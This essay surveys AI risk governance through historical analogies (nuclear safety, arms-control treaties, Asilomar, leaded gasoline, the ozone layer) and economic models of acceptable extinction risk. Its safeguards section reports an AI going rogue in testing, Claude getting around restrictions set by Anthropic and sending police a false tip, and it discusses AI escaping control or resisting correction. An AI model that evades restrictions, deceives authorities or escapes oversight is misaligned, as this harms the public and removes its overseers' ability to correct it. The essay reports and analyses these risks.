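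Heninger is answering people who think a future without advanced AI would be terrible. Scott Alexander, for example, wrote that without it there is a better than even chance that within a century people will be dead or "careening towards Venezuela." Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, wrote that the alternative to making AI go well is to wait for an asteroid to hit. Heninger notes that Toby Ord puts the existential risk from asteroids at about one in a million per century. If Heninger is right that society would get by without advanced AI, delaying it would do much less harm than Altman and Alexander suggest.

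Others fear that only a global police state could stop AI for long. Heninger responds with examples of technologies that ordinary institutions have held back for decades. Opposition from scientists and activists has prevented even research on geoengineering, the deliberate alteration of the climate. Regulators have nearly eliminated medical trials that infect volunteers on purpose. About ten countries have nuclear weapons, far fewer than could build them.

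These cases show that a long pause is possible, but not how likely one is, because Heninger chose technologies that people had managed to stop. He acknowledges that most technologies never face a ban and that effective bans take a concerted effort. The Soviet Union signed treaties against biological weapons but kept developing them.

Heninger argues that strict rules in a leading country can slow invention everywhere, since clusters of talented researchers are hard to rebuild and other countries mostly copy. Nuclear power fits this pattern, as China is building many reactors but their designs go back to before 1970. Slower invention is less reassuring for AI, because a copied model can do as much damage as the original.

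### Safeguards in layers

Robinson, who led transparency work on OpenAI's safety team, explained his resignation in an essay for *The Atlantic*. He wrote that the company "has thrived by trial and error" (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards*). He thinks this approach no longer works because failures become more serious as AI becomes more capable. As an example, he cited OpenAI's failure to stop its AI from going rogue during testing. He wants AI companies to adopt the nuclear industry's slow planning and layers of backup, so that one person's mistake can't lead to disaster. OpenAI answered that it is tightening security in its testing systems, working more with outside testers and improving its monitoring.

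The arithmetic of backups is attractive. If each of three safeguards fails once in 100 emergencies, and the failures are independent, all three fail together once in a million:

0.01 × 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.000001

Even if three backup systems would almost never fail together by coincidence, the overall risk is still about one in 1,000 if one emergency in 1,000 disables all three at once. At Fukushima, a single tsunami knocked out nearly all the backup generators. An AI company runs a similar risk if it uses copies of one model to write code, review it and watch for bad behavior.

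Nuclear fuel doesn't try to escape containment, but an AI system may work against its safeguards, and the company that builds it has to plan for that. Claude, for example, found ways around several of the restrictions Anthropic had put on it.

Robinson says that AI companies don't know how to work this carefully, "but other people do." That is true of management, since nuclear operators know how to train crews, investigate small faults and make it hard for one person to cause an accident. But they don't know how to contain an AI model, and they learned some of what they know from accidents.

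Hatz found that researchers who study domestic safety rules are fairly optimistic about borrowing such practices. One proposal would require developers to show that certain risks stay below a threshold set in advance. Another would have them decide beforehand which incidents they must report. With a reporting deadline of a few days, the Philadelphia police would not have waited 81 days to learn that Claude had sent them a false tip.

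Companies might adopt some of these practices without waiting for a law. In *AI giants are one big mistake away from catastrophe*, Bhardwaj calls the largest AI firms "hostages of one another" and argues that they could regulate themselves as the nuclear industry did. After Three Mile Island, American utilities founded an institute to inspect one another's plants, knowing that another accident could turn the public against all of them. But most of those utilities had a local monopoly, so they gained nothing when another utility got into trouble, whereas an AI company might win its rival's customers. The utilities also faced a federal regulator that could shut down their plants.

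### Treaties for bombs and for models

In May 2023, hundreds of AI researchers and other prominent figures signed a one-sentence statement saying that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, like preventing pandemics and nuclear war. Soon afterward, according to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2024), United Nations Secretary-General António Guterres suggested an AI equivalent of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civilian nuclear programs. The historian Röhrlich recalls in *Can nuclear history serve as a laboratory* that Altman had already named the agency as a precedent in testimony to the US Senate.

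The history is less encouraging than these proposals suggest. In 1946 the United States presented the Baruch Plan, which would have given an international body control of the raw materials for bombs and a monopoly on dangerous nuclear work. The Soviet Union rejected it as an attempt to preserve American dominance. The IAEA did not open until 1957, and Röhrlich argues that President Eisenhower proposed it partly to make nuclear technology acceptable and draw attention away from bombs. One study in Hatz's review concludes that the later treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons became possible only once each superpower was vulnerable to the other and both wanted to keep more countries from getting the bomb. China would have grounds similar to the Soviet Union's in 1946 to reject an AI treaty that kept American companies permanently ahead.

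AI is also harder to inspect. *Three Lenses on the AI Revolution* (Makrehchi, 2025) points out that the materials for a bomb are scarce, whereas AI models spread easily once someone releases them. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up one terabyte and fits on a drive the size of a phone, so inspectors could never count every copy.

Inspectors might be able to count the chips that companies use to train the largest AI models, because very few firms can make them. Another study in the review argues that inspectors could check compliance with an AI treaty about as well as they do with nuclear treaties, if they concentrate on chips and governments prepare the methods early. But chips are harder to detect than uranium because they aren't radioactive, and controlling them would not bring back a model already released. Chip controls are therefore more promising for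 limiting new models than for containing old ones.

Röhrlich finds it too simple to say, as some critics do, that an AI treaty is unlikely because AI has had no Hiroshima to show everyone the danger. The future of nuclear energy looked just as uncertain to the people who first tried to govern it, and several of them thought nobody could stop the bomb from spreading. The rules that emerged were the ones states would accept, even when stricter ones would have worked better.

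So uncertainty need not prevent an agreement, but the speed of AI progress might. In *The most important question nobody's asking about AI*, the podcaster Patel (2026) predicted in March 2026 that within 12 months almost anyone would be able to train a model as good as the best then available. That is surely an exaggeration, but if the best models kept only a one-year lead, rivals would catch up with the previous year's best models a dozen times in 12 years, the time between Hiroshima and the opening of the IAEA.

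### A race with no finish line

In 2024, a commission that advises the US Congress on China recommended a program like the Manhattan Project, "dedicated to racing to and acquiring" advanced AI. In February 2025, Energy Secretary Chris Wright called the AI race "Manhattan Project 2." In *The Manhattan Project Mindset*, the political scientist Gibbons (2026) cites both as signs that comparisons with nuclear weapons have come to dominate AI policy.

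The history of the Manhattan Project weakens the case for racing to build AI. American scientists feared that Germany would build a bomb first, but the Germans never came close. The Soviet Union, helped by spies, tested its own bomb in 1949, four years after the United States. Ord, whose study of the project is included in Hatz's review, concludes that AI secrets would leak at a similar rate even under wartime security. The leader would then have little time for safety research before its rivals caught up.

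The Manhattan Project also had a clear endpoint, a working bomb, which it reached with the test in the New Mexico desert in July 1945. AI keeps improving, so a government that is racing never reaches a point where it can safely stop. People who want to race can reply that AI will speed up AI research, so a lead of a few months could grow until nobody can catch up. This is possible, and it would make winning far more valuable, but it would also tempt each side to skip safety tests when a rival is close behind. In one model of such races, safety research can increase the danger if it encourages companies to release immature systems sooner.

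Gibbons also makes a less discussed comparison between the American president, who can order a nuclear attack without anyone else's consent, and the heads of a few AI companies, who decide when to release powerful models. She thinks it is useful because it draws attention to the danger of leaving such decisions to one person. Polls show that most Americans are uncomfortable with the president's sole authority, and some other nuclear powers require more than one person to agree.

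But Gibbons also points out where the comparison fails. A missile does harm directly, while a model does harm later, when malicious people use it. Nuclear weapons also have no equivalent to giving the public a tool that anyone can use and improve. She concludes that the US government needs more time to deal with the dangers. The difference in timing strengthens her case against leaving the decision to one person. A president may have only minutes to respond to incoming missiles, but a chief executive can wait a week for a second opinion before publishing a model, and has good reason to, because nobody can recall the model afterward.

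### Industrialization as a rival comparison

Patel wrote his essay after the US Department of War declared Anthropic a supply chain risk. Anthropic had refused to drop its limits on using its models for mass surveillance and autonomous weapons. The technology analyst Ben Thompson argued that if a private company had developed nuclear weapons and tried to dictate terms to the military, the government would have had every reason to destroy that company.

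Patel thinks this is the wrong comparison. A nuclear bomb does one thing, but AI has thousands of uses, which makes it more like industrialization. By Thompson's reasoning, a nineteenth-century government could have seized any factory it wanted. Factories eventually produced chemical weapons and bombers, but free societies responded by restricting particular weapons and uses. Patel wants governments to do the same with AI, for example by banning cyberattacks. He adds that several companies make advanced models, so the military could buy from another one.

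He also distrusts the idea of an AI regulator like the one for nuclear power, because officials could stretch a term like "catastrophic risk" to punish companies they dislike. Governments already have much to gain from AI. He estimates that a model could examine a picture from each of America's 100 million security cameras every ten seconds for about $30 billion a year, and the price is falling quickly.

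Patel is right that most uses of AI have little in common with a bomb. AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* raises the same objection to modeling AI policy on the IAEA. But the industrial approach depends on trial and error. For example, governments agreed to ban the use of poison gas in 1925, after armies had used it in the First World War. A ban on harmful uses also works by threatening people with punishment, which does not restrain a model that acts against its user's wishes. Patel concedes that private ownership would be unacceptable if one company gained a large enough lead to take over the world. His case depends on his forecast that there will be many competitors instead.

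Chakravorti (2026) takes the opposite view, that people are too quick to compare AI with the Industrial Revolution and should compare it with nuclear weapons, which in their early years brought brinkmanship under inadequate institutions. Makrehchi uses both comparisons, the nuclear one for rare catastrophes and the industrial one for changes in work and productivity. This seems sensible, because a hospital's scheduling software and a model that can design viruses don't need the same rules.

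### Lessons that carry over

Nuclear history is a guide to how companies and governments may behave with AI, because people run both industries. Rule changes halfway through construction were very expensive for American utilities. A regulator can spare AI companies some of that expense by announcing, before they start training a model, which tests it must pass, and by changing those tests only between models unless a new danger is urgent. Nuclear history can't show how dangerous AI is, or whether governments should speed it up or stop it.

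Diplomats can also start work on an AI treaty before anyone agrees on the size of the risk. They could begin with a modest measure that both the United States and China want, such as a hotline for reporting an AI system that has escaped its developer's control. A hotline would give the other country a chance to protect its computers, though it would not prevent the escape.

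## False alarms and missed warnings about other technologies

People who argue about AI cite other technologies besides nuclear power. Optimists list fears that now look foolish, including claims that novels would corrupt young readers, that railway travel would damage passengers' health, and that electric wiring and coffee endangered society. Pessimists list products that companies kept selling after the first warnings. British factory inspectors described the dangers of asbestos in 1898, for example, but Britain did not ban it completely until 1999.

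More examples of both false alarms and missed warnings are easy to find, so listing them can't show how often alarms turn out to be right. Learning from a single case requires working out what would have happened without the precautions that were taken, or with precautions that weren't, and that is often difficult.

### Gene splicing and the Asilomar meeting

In June 1971 the biologist Robert Pollack telephoned Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford University, about Berg's plan to combine DNA from SV40, a monkey virus that causes tumors in hamsters, with DNA from bacteria. The usual laboratory bacterium, *E. coli*, also lives in the human gut, and Pollack feared that the work might spread cancer. Berg made the combined DNA in 1972 but decided not to put it into bacteria. Berg (2004) recalls in *Asilomar and recombinant DNA* that people also feared new plagues and irreversible damage to the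 environment.

In July 1974 a committee chaired by Berg asked scientists to stop some experiments with recombinant DNA, which joins genes from different organisms. Apparently all of them complied. The following February, about 150 molecular biologists met at the Asilomar conference center in California and agreed to resume all but a few experiments, with stricter precautions for the riskier ones. The US National Institutes of Health made the resulting rules a condition of its funding, and companies followed them voluntarily.

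The danger from recombinant DNA research turned out to be close to nonexistent. Grace (2015), in *The Asilomar Conference*, reports that scientists still disagree about whether their predecessors should have known this, but adds that the precautions could have been reasonable anyway. Someone who sees a 5 percent chance of an epidemic may be right to prepare for it, even though the preparations will prove unnecessary 19 times out of 20.

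The pause lasted about seven months, but *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA* (Fredrickson, 1991) describes half a decade of hearings, draft laws and attempts to stop the research in court. At a 1976 hearing in Cambridge, Massachusetts, the mayor warned of "something that could crawl out of the laboratory, such as a Frankenstein," according to Cambridge Day. The city adopted stricter rules than the NIH, yet it became a world center of biotechnology. In MIT's *Beneath the biotech boom*, the historian Robin Scheffler argues that local rules helped by reassuring residents and companies. When the city accidentally left the rules out of its published bylaws, the company Biogen asked officials to put them back.

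The meeting also made laboratories safer. Fredrickson writes that researchers had previously handled viruses on open tables and sucked cultures into glass tubes by mouth, with only a cotton plug for protection. The NIH later relaxed its rules as evidence came in, and no epidemic followed. This is good evidence that the strictest rules were unnecessary, and scientists could get that evidence only because the rules were easy to change.

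Asilomar is weaker evidence that scientists would restrain themselves if a danger were real. Alexander Capron, a law professor who attended, recalls in WBHM's *50 years after a seminal conference, big questions about biotechnology remain* that most participants were excited about doing the work. The organizers kept biological weapons off the agenda. Researchers developed a weakened strain of *E. coli* that was supposed to die outside the laboratory, but it was hardier than they thought.

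### Golden Rice

The World Health Organization has estimated that a lack of vitamin A blinds 250,000 to 500,000 children a year, and that half of them die within a year of losing their sight. In 2000 the biologists Ingo Potrykus and Peter Beyer announced that they had added genes to rice so that the grain contained beta-carotene, which the body turns into vitamin A. Greenpeace objected that nobody could eat enough of this "Golden Rice" for it to help. This was fair of the first version, but a 2005 version contained up to 23 times as much beta-carotene.

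The Philippines did not let farmers grow Golden Rice until 2021. In April 2024 an appeals court there revoked the permit, after Greenpeace and other groups argued that nobody had shown the crop to be safe. The economists Justus Wesseler and David Zilberman estimated in 2014 that India had lost about 1.4 million years of life because of the delay in introducing the rice. A large review by the US National Academies in 2016 found no good evidence that the genetically modified crops then on sale were riskier to eat than ordinary ones.

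Opponents helped delay golden rice, but the anthropologist Glenn Davis Stone and the development researcher Dominic Glover have pointed out that it also wasn't ready, because early varieties yielded less than the ones farmers already grew. Meanwhile, the Philippines cut vitamin A deficiency among young children from about 40 percent in 2003 to 15 percent in 2008 by other means, including capsules. Precaution was wasteful in this case, but the number of children it harmed is much less certain than either side suggests.

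### Leaded gasoline

In 1921 Thomas Midgley, an engineer at General Motors, discovered that a lead compound stopped engines from knocking. Doctors already knew that lead was poisonous. In October 1924 five workers at a New Jersey refinery died after exposure to the compound. The manufacturer suspended sales the next year while a government committee investigated. The committee studied about 250 men for a few months, found no grounds for a ban and recommended more research.

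The industry then paid for most of that research for about 40 years. Its leading scientist, Robert Kehoe, held that critics had to prove leaded gasoline harmed the public before anyone restricted it. Midgley knew that alcohol also prevented knocking, but General Motors could not have patented it.

The United States began to phase out leaded gasoline in the 1970s, and Algeria, the last country to sell it for cars, stopped in 2021. By one 2022 estimate, Americans alive in 2015 had lost a combined 824 million IQ points to lead exposure, or about 2.6 points each. People took decades to learn from the error because a child who loses three IQ points has no visible injury. This was a clear failure to take precautions, since the government had an early warning and a possible substitute.

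### The ozone layer and the year 2000 bug

Midgley also helped introduce chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), the refrigerants that Nielsen uses as his example of an error nobody could see. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland calculated that CFCs would drift into the upper atmosphere, break apart in sunlight and release chlorine. The chlorine would destroy ozone, which protects living things from ultraviolet radiation. The United States banned most CFC aerosol sprays in 1978, seven years before British scientists reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica.

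In 1987, before scientists had confirmed that CFCs were causing the Antarctic ozone hole, governments agreed in the Montreal Protocol to halve CFC production. They later agreed to end it. In a NASA simulation of a world without the agreement, two-thirds of the ozone disappears by 2065. With the agreement in place, scientists expect the Antarctic hole to close by about 2066. Precaution almost certainly prevented a disaster, but someone who looked only at the outcome might think Molina and Rowland's warning about CFCs was a false alarm.

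The year 2000 computer bug is harder to judge. Programmers had saved memory by storing years as two digits, so a computer might read 2000 as 1900. Governments and companies spent hundreds of billions of dollars on repairs, and very little went wrong when the day came. This could be because the repairs worked or because the danger was never serious.

Italy and Russia started fixing the Y2K bug late and spent much less, but they had few serious problems, so some of the spending elsewhere was probably wasted. However, they also used software that American companies had already fixed. Some missed errors did harm. In England, a hospital computer in Sheffield miscalculated women's ages, and more than 150 of them received the wrong estimate of their risk of having a baby with Down syndrome.

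The sedative thalidomide went on sale in West Germany in 1957 and caused severe birth defects in thousands of babies there. In the United States, government reviewer Frances Kelsey refused to approve it without more evidence, and fewer than 20 American babies were affected, mostly through samples that doctors had handed out.

### Eighty-eight alleged false alarms

Critics of regulation have published many examples of needless precaution. Hansen and Tickner checked 88 of them in *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, a chapter of the European Environment Agency's *Late lessons from early warnings* (2013). They counted a case as a false alarm only if a government had acted against a suspected risk and scientists later had at least "high confidence" (67 percent or more) that the risk did not exist. As evidence, they preferred international scientific reviews, then national ones, then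 journal articles.

Only four cases passed. Counting the verdicts in their full list gives the following:

| Verdict | Cases | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The risk was real | 28 | Acid rain |
| Scientists had not settled the matter | 32 | Mobile phones |
| No government acted | 11 | The measles-mumps-rubella vaccine and autism |
| The critics considered only part of the risk | 7 | Nuclear power |
| Reducing one risk would have increased another | 6 | Nitrites in cured meat |
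| False alarm | 4 | Saccharin |

The critics' lists of false alarms were plainly unreliable. One book from 1994 even included the destruction of the ozone layer. But the definition of a false alarm is narrow. It excludes the false fear that a vaccine caused autism, which led parents to leave their children unprotected, because no government restricted the vaccine. It also excludes a rule that is ten times too strict, as long as the risk is real.

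The 32 unsettled cases matter even more. Hansen and Tickner judged another 32 cases to be either real risks or false alarms, and only four of those were false alarms. If all the unsettled risks turned out to be imaginary, and governments had acted on every one, there would be 36 false alarms and 28 real risks. The unsettled cases include genetically modified organisms, on which the evidence has since become more reassuring. Hansen and Tickner admit that other researchers might sort some cases differently.

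They conclude that false alarms are "few and far between" compared with missed warnings, but their method can't show this. They took most of the 88 cases from a handful of critics' publications, while the agency's editors chose the missed warnings because they were missed. The agency looked for false alarms for its first volume, in 2001, and found none strong enough to include, although edie's *Precautionary principle important for decision-makers, new research shows* mentions the year 2000 bug as a candidate for later study. A fair comparison would start with warnings listed before anyone knew how they would turn out.

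Two of the four false alarms did not involve restricting technology. In one, the US government encouraged farmers to plant extra corn because it wrongly expected a crop disease to return. In the other, a new flu virus infected soldiers in New Jersey in 1976 and killed one. It resembled the 1918 virus, so President Ford decided to vaccinate the whole country. About 40 million people got the vaccine, some developed a paralyzing nerve disorder, and the epidemic never came. One adviser had suggested making the vaccine and storing it until there was a clearer sign of danger. Officials thought distribution would then take too long, but waiting would have avoided most of the harm.

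### Panics that repeat

Many of the optimists' favorite examples concern entertainment. In 1941 the pediatrician Mary Preston concluded that more than half of the children she had studied were severely addicted to crime dramas on the radio and at the movies. Orben (2020), in *The Sisyphean Cycle of Technology Panics*, traces similar fears about novels, comic books, television, video games and social media. Orben, a psychologist, describes a cycle with four stages:

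1. People start to worry about a new technology, especially its effect on children.
2. Politicians take up the cause and ask scientists for answers.
3. Scientists start again from nothing, because they have no general theory to build on.
4. Before they finish, a newer technology arrives and the worry moves to it.

*Technology Panic Attacks, From Radio to Social Media, With Amy Orben* (2020), from ITIF, a think tank that favors innovation, introduces Orben's research on technology panics with a complaint about "generations of fear mongers." But Orben did not count how many of the fears were wrong. On her account, evidence never settled the matter, and people stopped worrying about radio because they had started to worry about television, which can happen whether or not a fear is justified.

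Orben's research is still a good reason to distrust the early stages of a panic. In the 1950s, for example, politicians restricted comic books after the psychiatrist Fredric Wertham blamed them for juvenile delinquency, but teenage aggression remained a problem. The pattern may well apply to worries about children and chatbots. It is much less relevant to whether an AI system could escape human control, because the panic over radio was not about losing control of the technology.

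### Technologies that people held back

The optimists' list includes only technologies that people went on to use. It leaves out those that people held back, so it may make invention look safer than it would be without restraint. Grace (2022), in *Let's think about slowing down AI*, argues that such restraint is common. Her examples include human cloning, biological weapons, some recreational drugs and the genetic modification of people. A scientist in China who edited the genes of babies went to prison.

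Restraint can also do great harm. Grace notes that American regulators banned human trials of vaccines against strep A bacteria from the 1970s to the 2000s, although the bacteria kill about 500,000 people a year. That comes to 12.5 million deaths over 25 years, but the ban is responsible for only part of this toll, perhaps a small part, because nobody knows when researchers would have found a working vaccine. Nearly two decades after the ban ended, there was still no licensed vaccine.

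Like Heninger's cases, these examples show that restraint is possible but not how often it succeeds. AI Impacts' researchers have investigated three of the 14 cases listed in *Incentivized technologies not pursued*. It is also unclear how tempting some of the technologies were, and AI Impacts' *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?* names this as the biggest reason for doubt. A vaccine that arrives a month early can save thousands of lives without earning its maker much more money, whereas AI companies expect to keep a large share of the revenue from their models.

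The same essay also argues that halving the number of nuclear plants roughly halves the waste, but halving the number of AI systems would help much less if a single one could endanger everyone. Grace's study of Asilomar makes a similar point about safety rules, using the example of an organism that escapes from a laboratory about once a month until better procedures halve the chance. If the organism causes stomachaches, the procedures prevent half of them, but if it would destroy civilization, they delay that by only about a month.

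### The coffee argument

According to algon33's *the doomers were right*, Yann LeCun, a pioneer of modern AI, has compared fears of AI doom to old fears about coffee. Scott Alexander examines this kind of argument on his blog, Astral Codex Ten. It holds that AI will be safe because people's fears about coffee proved wrong. Alexander compares this to reasoning that AI must be a kind of fish because someone once wrongly denied that halibut are fish.

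Alexander then considers a better version of the argument, in which the coffee example might be meant to remind people of many other needless panics. But people have also ignored many dangers, such as tobacco and leaded gasoline. To use the reminder as evidence, an optimist would have to show that needless panics are more common than ignored dangers, and he doubts that anyone has done this or could. An example is also very weak evidence if the person offering it went looking for one that fit.

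Alexander admits that his own side argues in a similar way. The computer scientist Stuart Russell often points out that Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction less than a day after the physicist Ernest Rutherford dismissed the idea of getting energy from atoms. This example shows that experts can be wrong about what is impossible, but it is not evidence that superintelligent AI in particular is possible.

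Kings feared that coffeehouses would breed revolution, and Alexander notes that people did organize in them before the Glorious Revolution in England and the French Revolution. The fear was justified from the kings' point of view, so coffee is a poor example of a false alarm.

A more careful optimist would choose a reference class, the set of past cases to compare AI with, but the forecast depends on which cases are chosen. Comparing AI with radio and comic books suggests a panic that fades, while comparing it with industrial chemicals suggests serious harm that governments can eventually control. Some pessimists prefer to compare it with the arrival of human beings, who helped drive mammoths and many other large animals to extinction.

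No rule determines which past technologies AI should be compared with, but some comparisons are better than others. One way to judge them is to ask why an old fear proved wrong. Bacteria with added genes mostly competed poorly outside the laboratory, so an optimist who cites Asilomar should have some reason to think that an escaped AI system would be feeble too. A pessimist who cites leaded gasoline should explain why AI companies and governments would overlook the harm for decades when so many people are already looking for it.

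### How much a clean record can prove

Suppose that someone finds 50 past technologies that really are comparable to AI, and that none of them caused a global disaster. If each had the same chance *p* of doing so, the chance of getting through all 50 safely would be (1 − *p*)^50. Setting this equal to 5 percent gives the highest risk that the record can't rule out at 95 percent confidence:

(1 − *p*)^50 = 0.05

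*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/50) ≈ 5.8 percent

So 50 successes in a row are compatible with a risk of almost 6 percent for the next technology. This is an upper limit, and the true risk could be zero. An optimist would need about 3,000 comparable successes in a row to lower the limit to 0.1 percent.

There have been far more than 3,000 inventions, but hardly any could have caused a global disaster, so we learn little about the danger of AI from the harmlessness of the rest. If only three past technologies were powerful enough to count, nuclear weapons among them, the same formula gives an upper limit of 63 percent. The record of technology as a whole is good evidence that most new products are worth having, but it can't rule out a large risk from an unusual one.

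The record has a further weakness when the disaster is extinction, because nobody would be left to record it. Suppose 1,000 civilizations on separate planets each develop 50 technologies, and each technology has a 1 percent chance of killing everyone on its planet. About 605 of the civilizations would survive. If another 1,000 civilizations did the same with a 10 percent chance per technology, only about five would survive. Historians in all 610 surviving civilizations would find no extinctions caused by technology in their own past, including historians in the five that had been very lucky.

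Survival is still some evidence of safety. Of the 610 surviving civilizations, 605 are on the safer planets, so a historian who reasoned as a randomly chosen survivor would conclude that their own planet is probably one of the safer ones. Philosophers disagree about whether people may reason this way about their own existence, and therefore about how much the survivor effect weakens the record.

Smaller disasters are better evidence because people survive to record them. No single accident with any technology has killed even 1 percent of humanity. If small accidents are usually much more common than large ones, this suggests that accidents big enough to kill everyone are very rare. The reasoning works well for chemical plants and aircraft, whose accidents vary widely in size. It is weaker for AI if, as Yudkowsky expects, a system would cause only minor trouble until it was capable enough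 to stop people from correcting it.

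## Weighing faster growth against a risk of catastrophe

Suppose an accelerationist and a pessimist agree that advanced AI would make people much richer and might also kill everyone. They would still have to decide how large a chance of extinction the benefits could justify. Economists and philosophers have tried to calculate the acceptable risk, and their answers range from almost none to more than 90 percent. Most of that range comes from different assumptions about what people value and what waiting would achieve, not from disagreement about how AI works.

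### A machine that makes people rich

The economist Charles Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, imagines a society that can run an advanced AI for as long as it likes. Each year of use raises everyone's income at a rate *g* but also carries a chance *δ* of killing everyone. The only decision is how many years, *T*, to run it:

income afterward = income today × e^(gT)

chance of survival = e^(−δT)

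To keep things simple, all the growth and all the risk arrive at once, and the survivors then keep the same income forever.

The society should keep going as long as another year of growth is worth more than the lives it endangers. To compare the two, Jones uses a utility function, *u(c)*, which measures how good life is at income *c*, with death counting as zero. The value of a year of life, as a multiple of a year's income, is then

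v = u(c) ÷ (u′(c) × c)

where *u′(c)* is the extra utility from one more dollar. Another year of running the AI costs *δ* × *v* in expected lives and gains *g* in income, so the right time to stop is when

v = g ÷ δ

American policymakers value a life at about $10 million. Over the 40 years that a 40-year-old might have left, that is $250,000 a year, or about six times what the average American consumes, so *v* is about 6 today. Jones sets *g* at 10 percent, five times the usual American growth rate, and *δ* at 1 percent. The society should therefore run the AI until *v* reaches 10.

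How long that takes depends on how quickly extra income loses its value. With logarithmic utility, every doubling of income improves life by the same amount, whether it is from $20,000 to $40,000 or from $2 million to $4 million. If today's income counts as 1, both *u* and *v* equal 6 + ln *c*, so

6 + ln c = 10

c = e^4 ≈ 55

Income takes 40 years to grow 55-fold at 10 percent a year. The chance of extinction over that time is 1 − e^(−0.4), or about 33 percent. A society with these preferences should accept that risk in return for the higher income. But if *δ* is 2 percent, *g* ÷ *δ* is only 5, which is less than 6, so the society should never switch the AI on. Jones describes both values of *δ* as "completely made up."

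### Why the acceptable risk falls so steeply

Economists often assume that extra income loses its value faster than this. In the standard formula, a number called *γ* (gamma) sets the speed, and logarithmic utility is the case where *γ* is 1. When *γ* is 2, Jones's utility function becomes 7 − 1/*c*. It equals 6 today and can never reach 7, however rich people get. The value of a year of life is then 7*c* − 1, which rises much faster with income:

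7c − 1 = 10

c = 11/7 ≈ 1.57

Now the society should stop after 4.5 years, when income is 57 percent higher, having taken a 4 percent chance of extinction. When *γ* is 3, it should stop after 2.4 years, having taken a 2 percent chance of extinction.

Even infinite wealth would not change this much. If the alternative were to stay at today's income forever, a single gamble on infinite wealth would be worth taking only if

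(1 − risk) × 7 > 6

risk < 1/7 ≈ 14 percent

Incomes in the United States also grow by about 2 percent a year without AI, so the gain from the gamble is smaller than this suggests. Jones accounts for that growth in a second model, and the limit falls to 7 percent.

The same reasoning implies that poor people should accept larger risks than rich people, because extra income does more for them. A laborer who earns $1,000 a year might reasonably take a risk that a programmer would refuse. But the two can't choose separately, since extinction would kill them both.

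### If AI also lengthens lives

In his second model, Jones treats extinction as a one-time risk that people take when they adopt AI. He calculates the largest risk worth taking if AI raises growth from 2 to 10 percent a year, and then if it also halves the death rate, increasing average lifespan from 100 to 200 years.

| γ | Faster growth only | Faster growth and longer lives |
|---|---|---|
| 1.01 (almost logarithmic) | 35% | 57% |
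| 2 | 4.9% | 29% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% |

A second car is worth less to its owner than the first, but in this model a second century of life is worth as much as the first apart from ordinary discounting. Jones says that longer lives and extinction are "in the same units." In the simplest case, with no discounting and no change in income, the largest acceptable risk is

1 − (100 years ÷ 200 years) = 50 percent

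Giving more weight to future generations can lower or raise the acceptable risk of extinction. Suppose AI brings infinite wealth and *γ* is 2. If lives stay the same length, discounting the future less lowers the acceptable risk from 7 to 3 percent, because the loss of future generations counts for more. If AI also halves the death rate, discounting the future less raises the acceptable risk from 30 to 91 percent, because every future generation gets the longer lives.

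That last figure depends on the implausible assumption that the death rate will never improve without AI. If ordinary medicine could achieve the same thing a century later, refusing the gamble would only delay longer lives by a century, while losing it would mean extinction. Jones also treats a 10 percent chance of extinction as no worse than the certain death of 10 percent of the population. He acknowledges that many people disagree, and their view would lower all of these limits.

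### How much to spend on safety

A society can also pay to make the gamble safer. Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?*, starts from the COVID-19 pandemic, when the United States gave up about 4 percent of its gross domestic product (GDP) to address a mortality risk of roughly 0.3 percent. At $10 million a life, avoiding a 1 percent risk of death is worth much more:

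$10 million × 0.01 = $100,000 per person

That is more than a year's GDP per person. Spread over 20 years, it comes to $5,000 a year, so spending about 5 percent of GDP could be justified if it removed the risk.

Nobody knows whether the spending would work. Jones's full model allows for spending that works only partly, and in most of the cases he considers, spending at least 1 percent of GDP a year is still worthwhile. One percent of US GDP is about $300 billion, similar to what the country spends on fire safety. Jones's result gives no weight to future generations. Klement reports in *Preventing the Terminator scenario* that the figure can rise to 29.5 percent of GDP if people give weight to their descendants.

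Shulman and Thornley argue similarly in *Longtermism's Limited Role* that the cost-benefit analysis governments already use would justify spending much more on preventing catastrophes, including nuclear wars, pandemics and AI disasters. An optimist about AI can accept this argument, since it does not require anyone to stop building AI.

### Whether growth can make the world safer

In Jones's models, a society that never uses AI runs no risk of extinction. Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, instead assume that the world is already dangerous, because people have nuclear weapons and may soon be able to engineer viruses. If the yearly risk of catastrophe never falls toward zero, a catastrophe will eventually happen however fast technology advances. If the risk eventually falls, faster progress means fewer years spent in danger.

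Growth can also help reduce the risk. As people get richer, an extra dollar matters less to them and staying alive matters more, so they become willing to give up more income for safety. The same sharply diminishing returns that made Jones's society cautious about AI therefore make growth protective here. In the main model, humanity has a chance of lasting indefinitely only if *γ* is above 1. In that case, the yearly risk rises at first, while people are too poor to spend much on safety, and falls later.

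In one simulation by Trammell and Aschenbrenner, the risk of catastrophe is 0.1 percent a year today and peaks in about 25 years. Humanity has a 65 percent chance of surviving indefinitely. A sudden ten-year leap in technology would skip ten years of risk, about 1.1 percent in total, and raise the chance of survival slightly, to 65.7 percent. Trammell and Aschenbrenner chose some of the numbers partly to make the graph clear.

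The result depends on whether the danger builds up with each year or comes with each invention. A stockpile of warheads is dangerous every year it exists, while switching on a new kind of AI may be a one-time risk. If ten inventions each carry a 1 percent chance of extinction, the total risk is about 10 percent whether they take ten years or a hundred, and only leaving some of them uninvented would lower it. Trammell and Aschenbrenner accept that when the risk comes with each invention, a complete halt is safest and the effect of going faster is ambiguous. Fears about AI mostly concern this kind of risk, so the pair's main result supports accelerating AI less strongly than accelerating growth in general.

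The effect of faster growth on risk also depends on which technologies speed up. Trammell and Aschenbrenner give an example in which safety measures improve on a fixed schedule while everything else accelerates, and the chance of long-term survival falls to zero. Faster AI development would resemble this example if safety research did not keep up.

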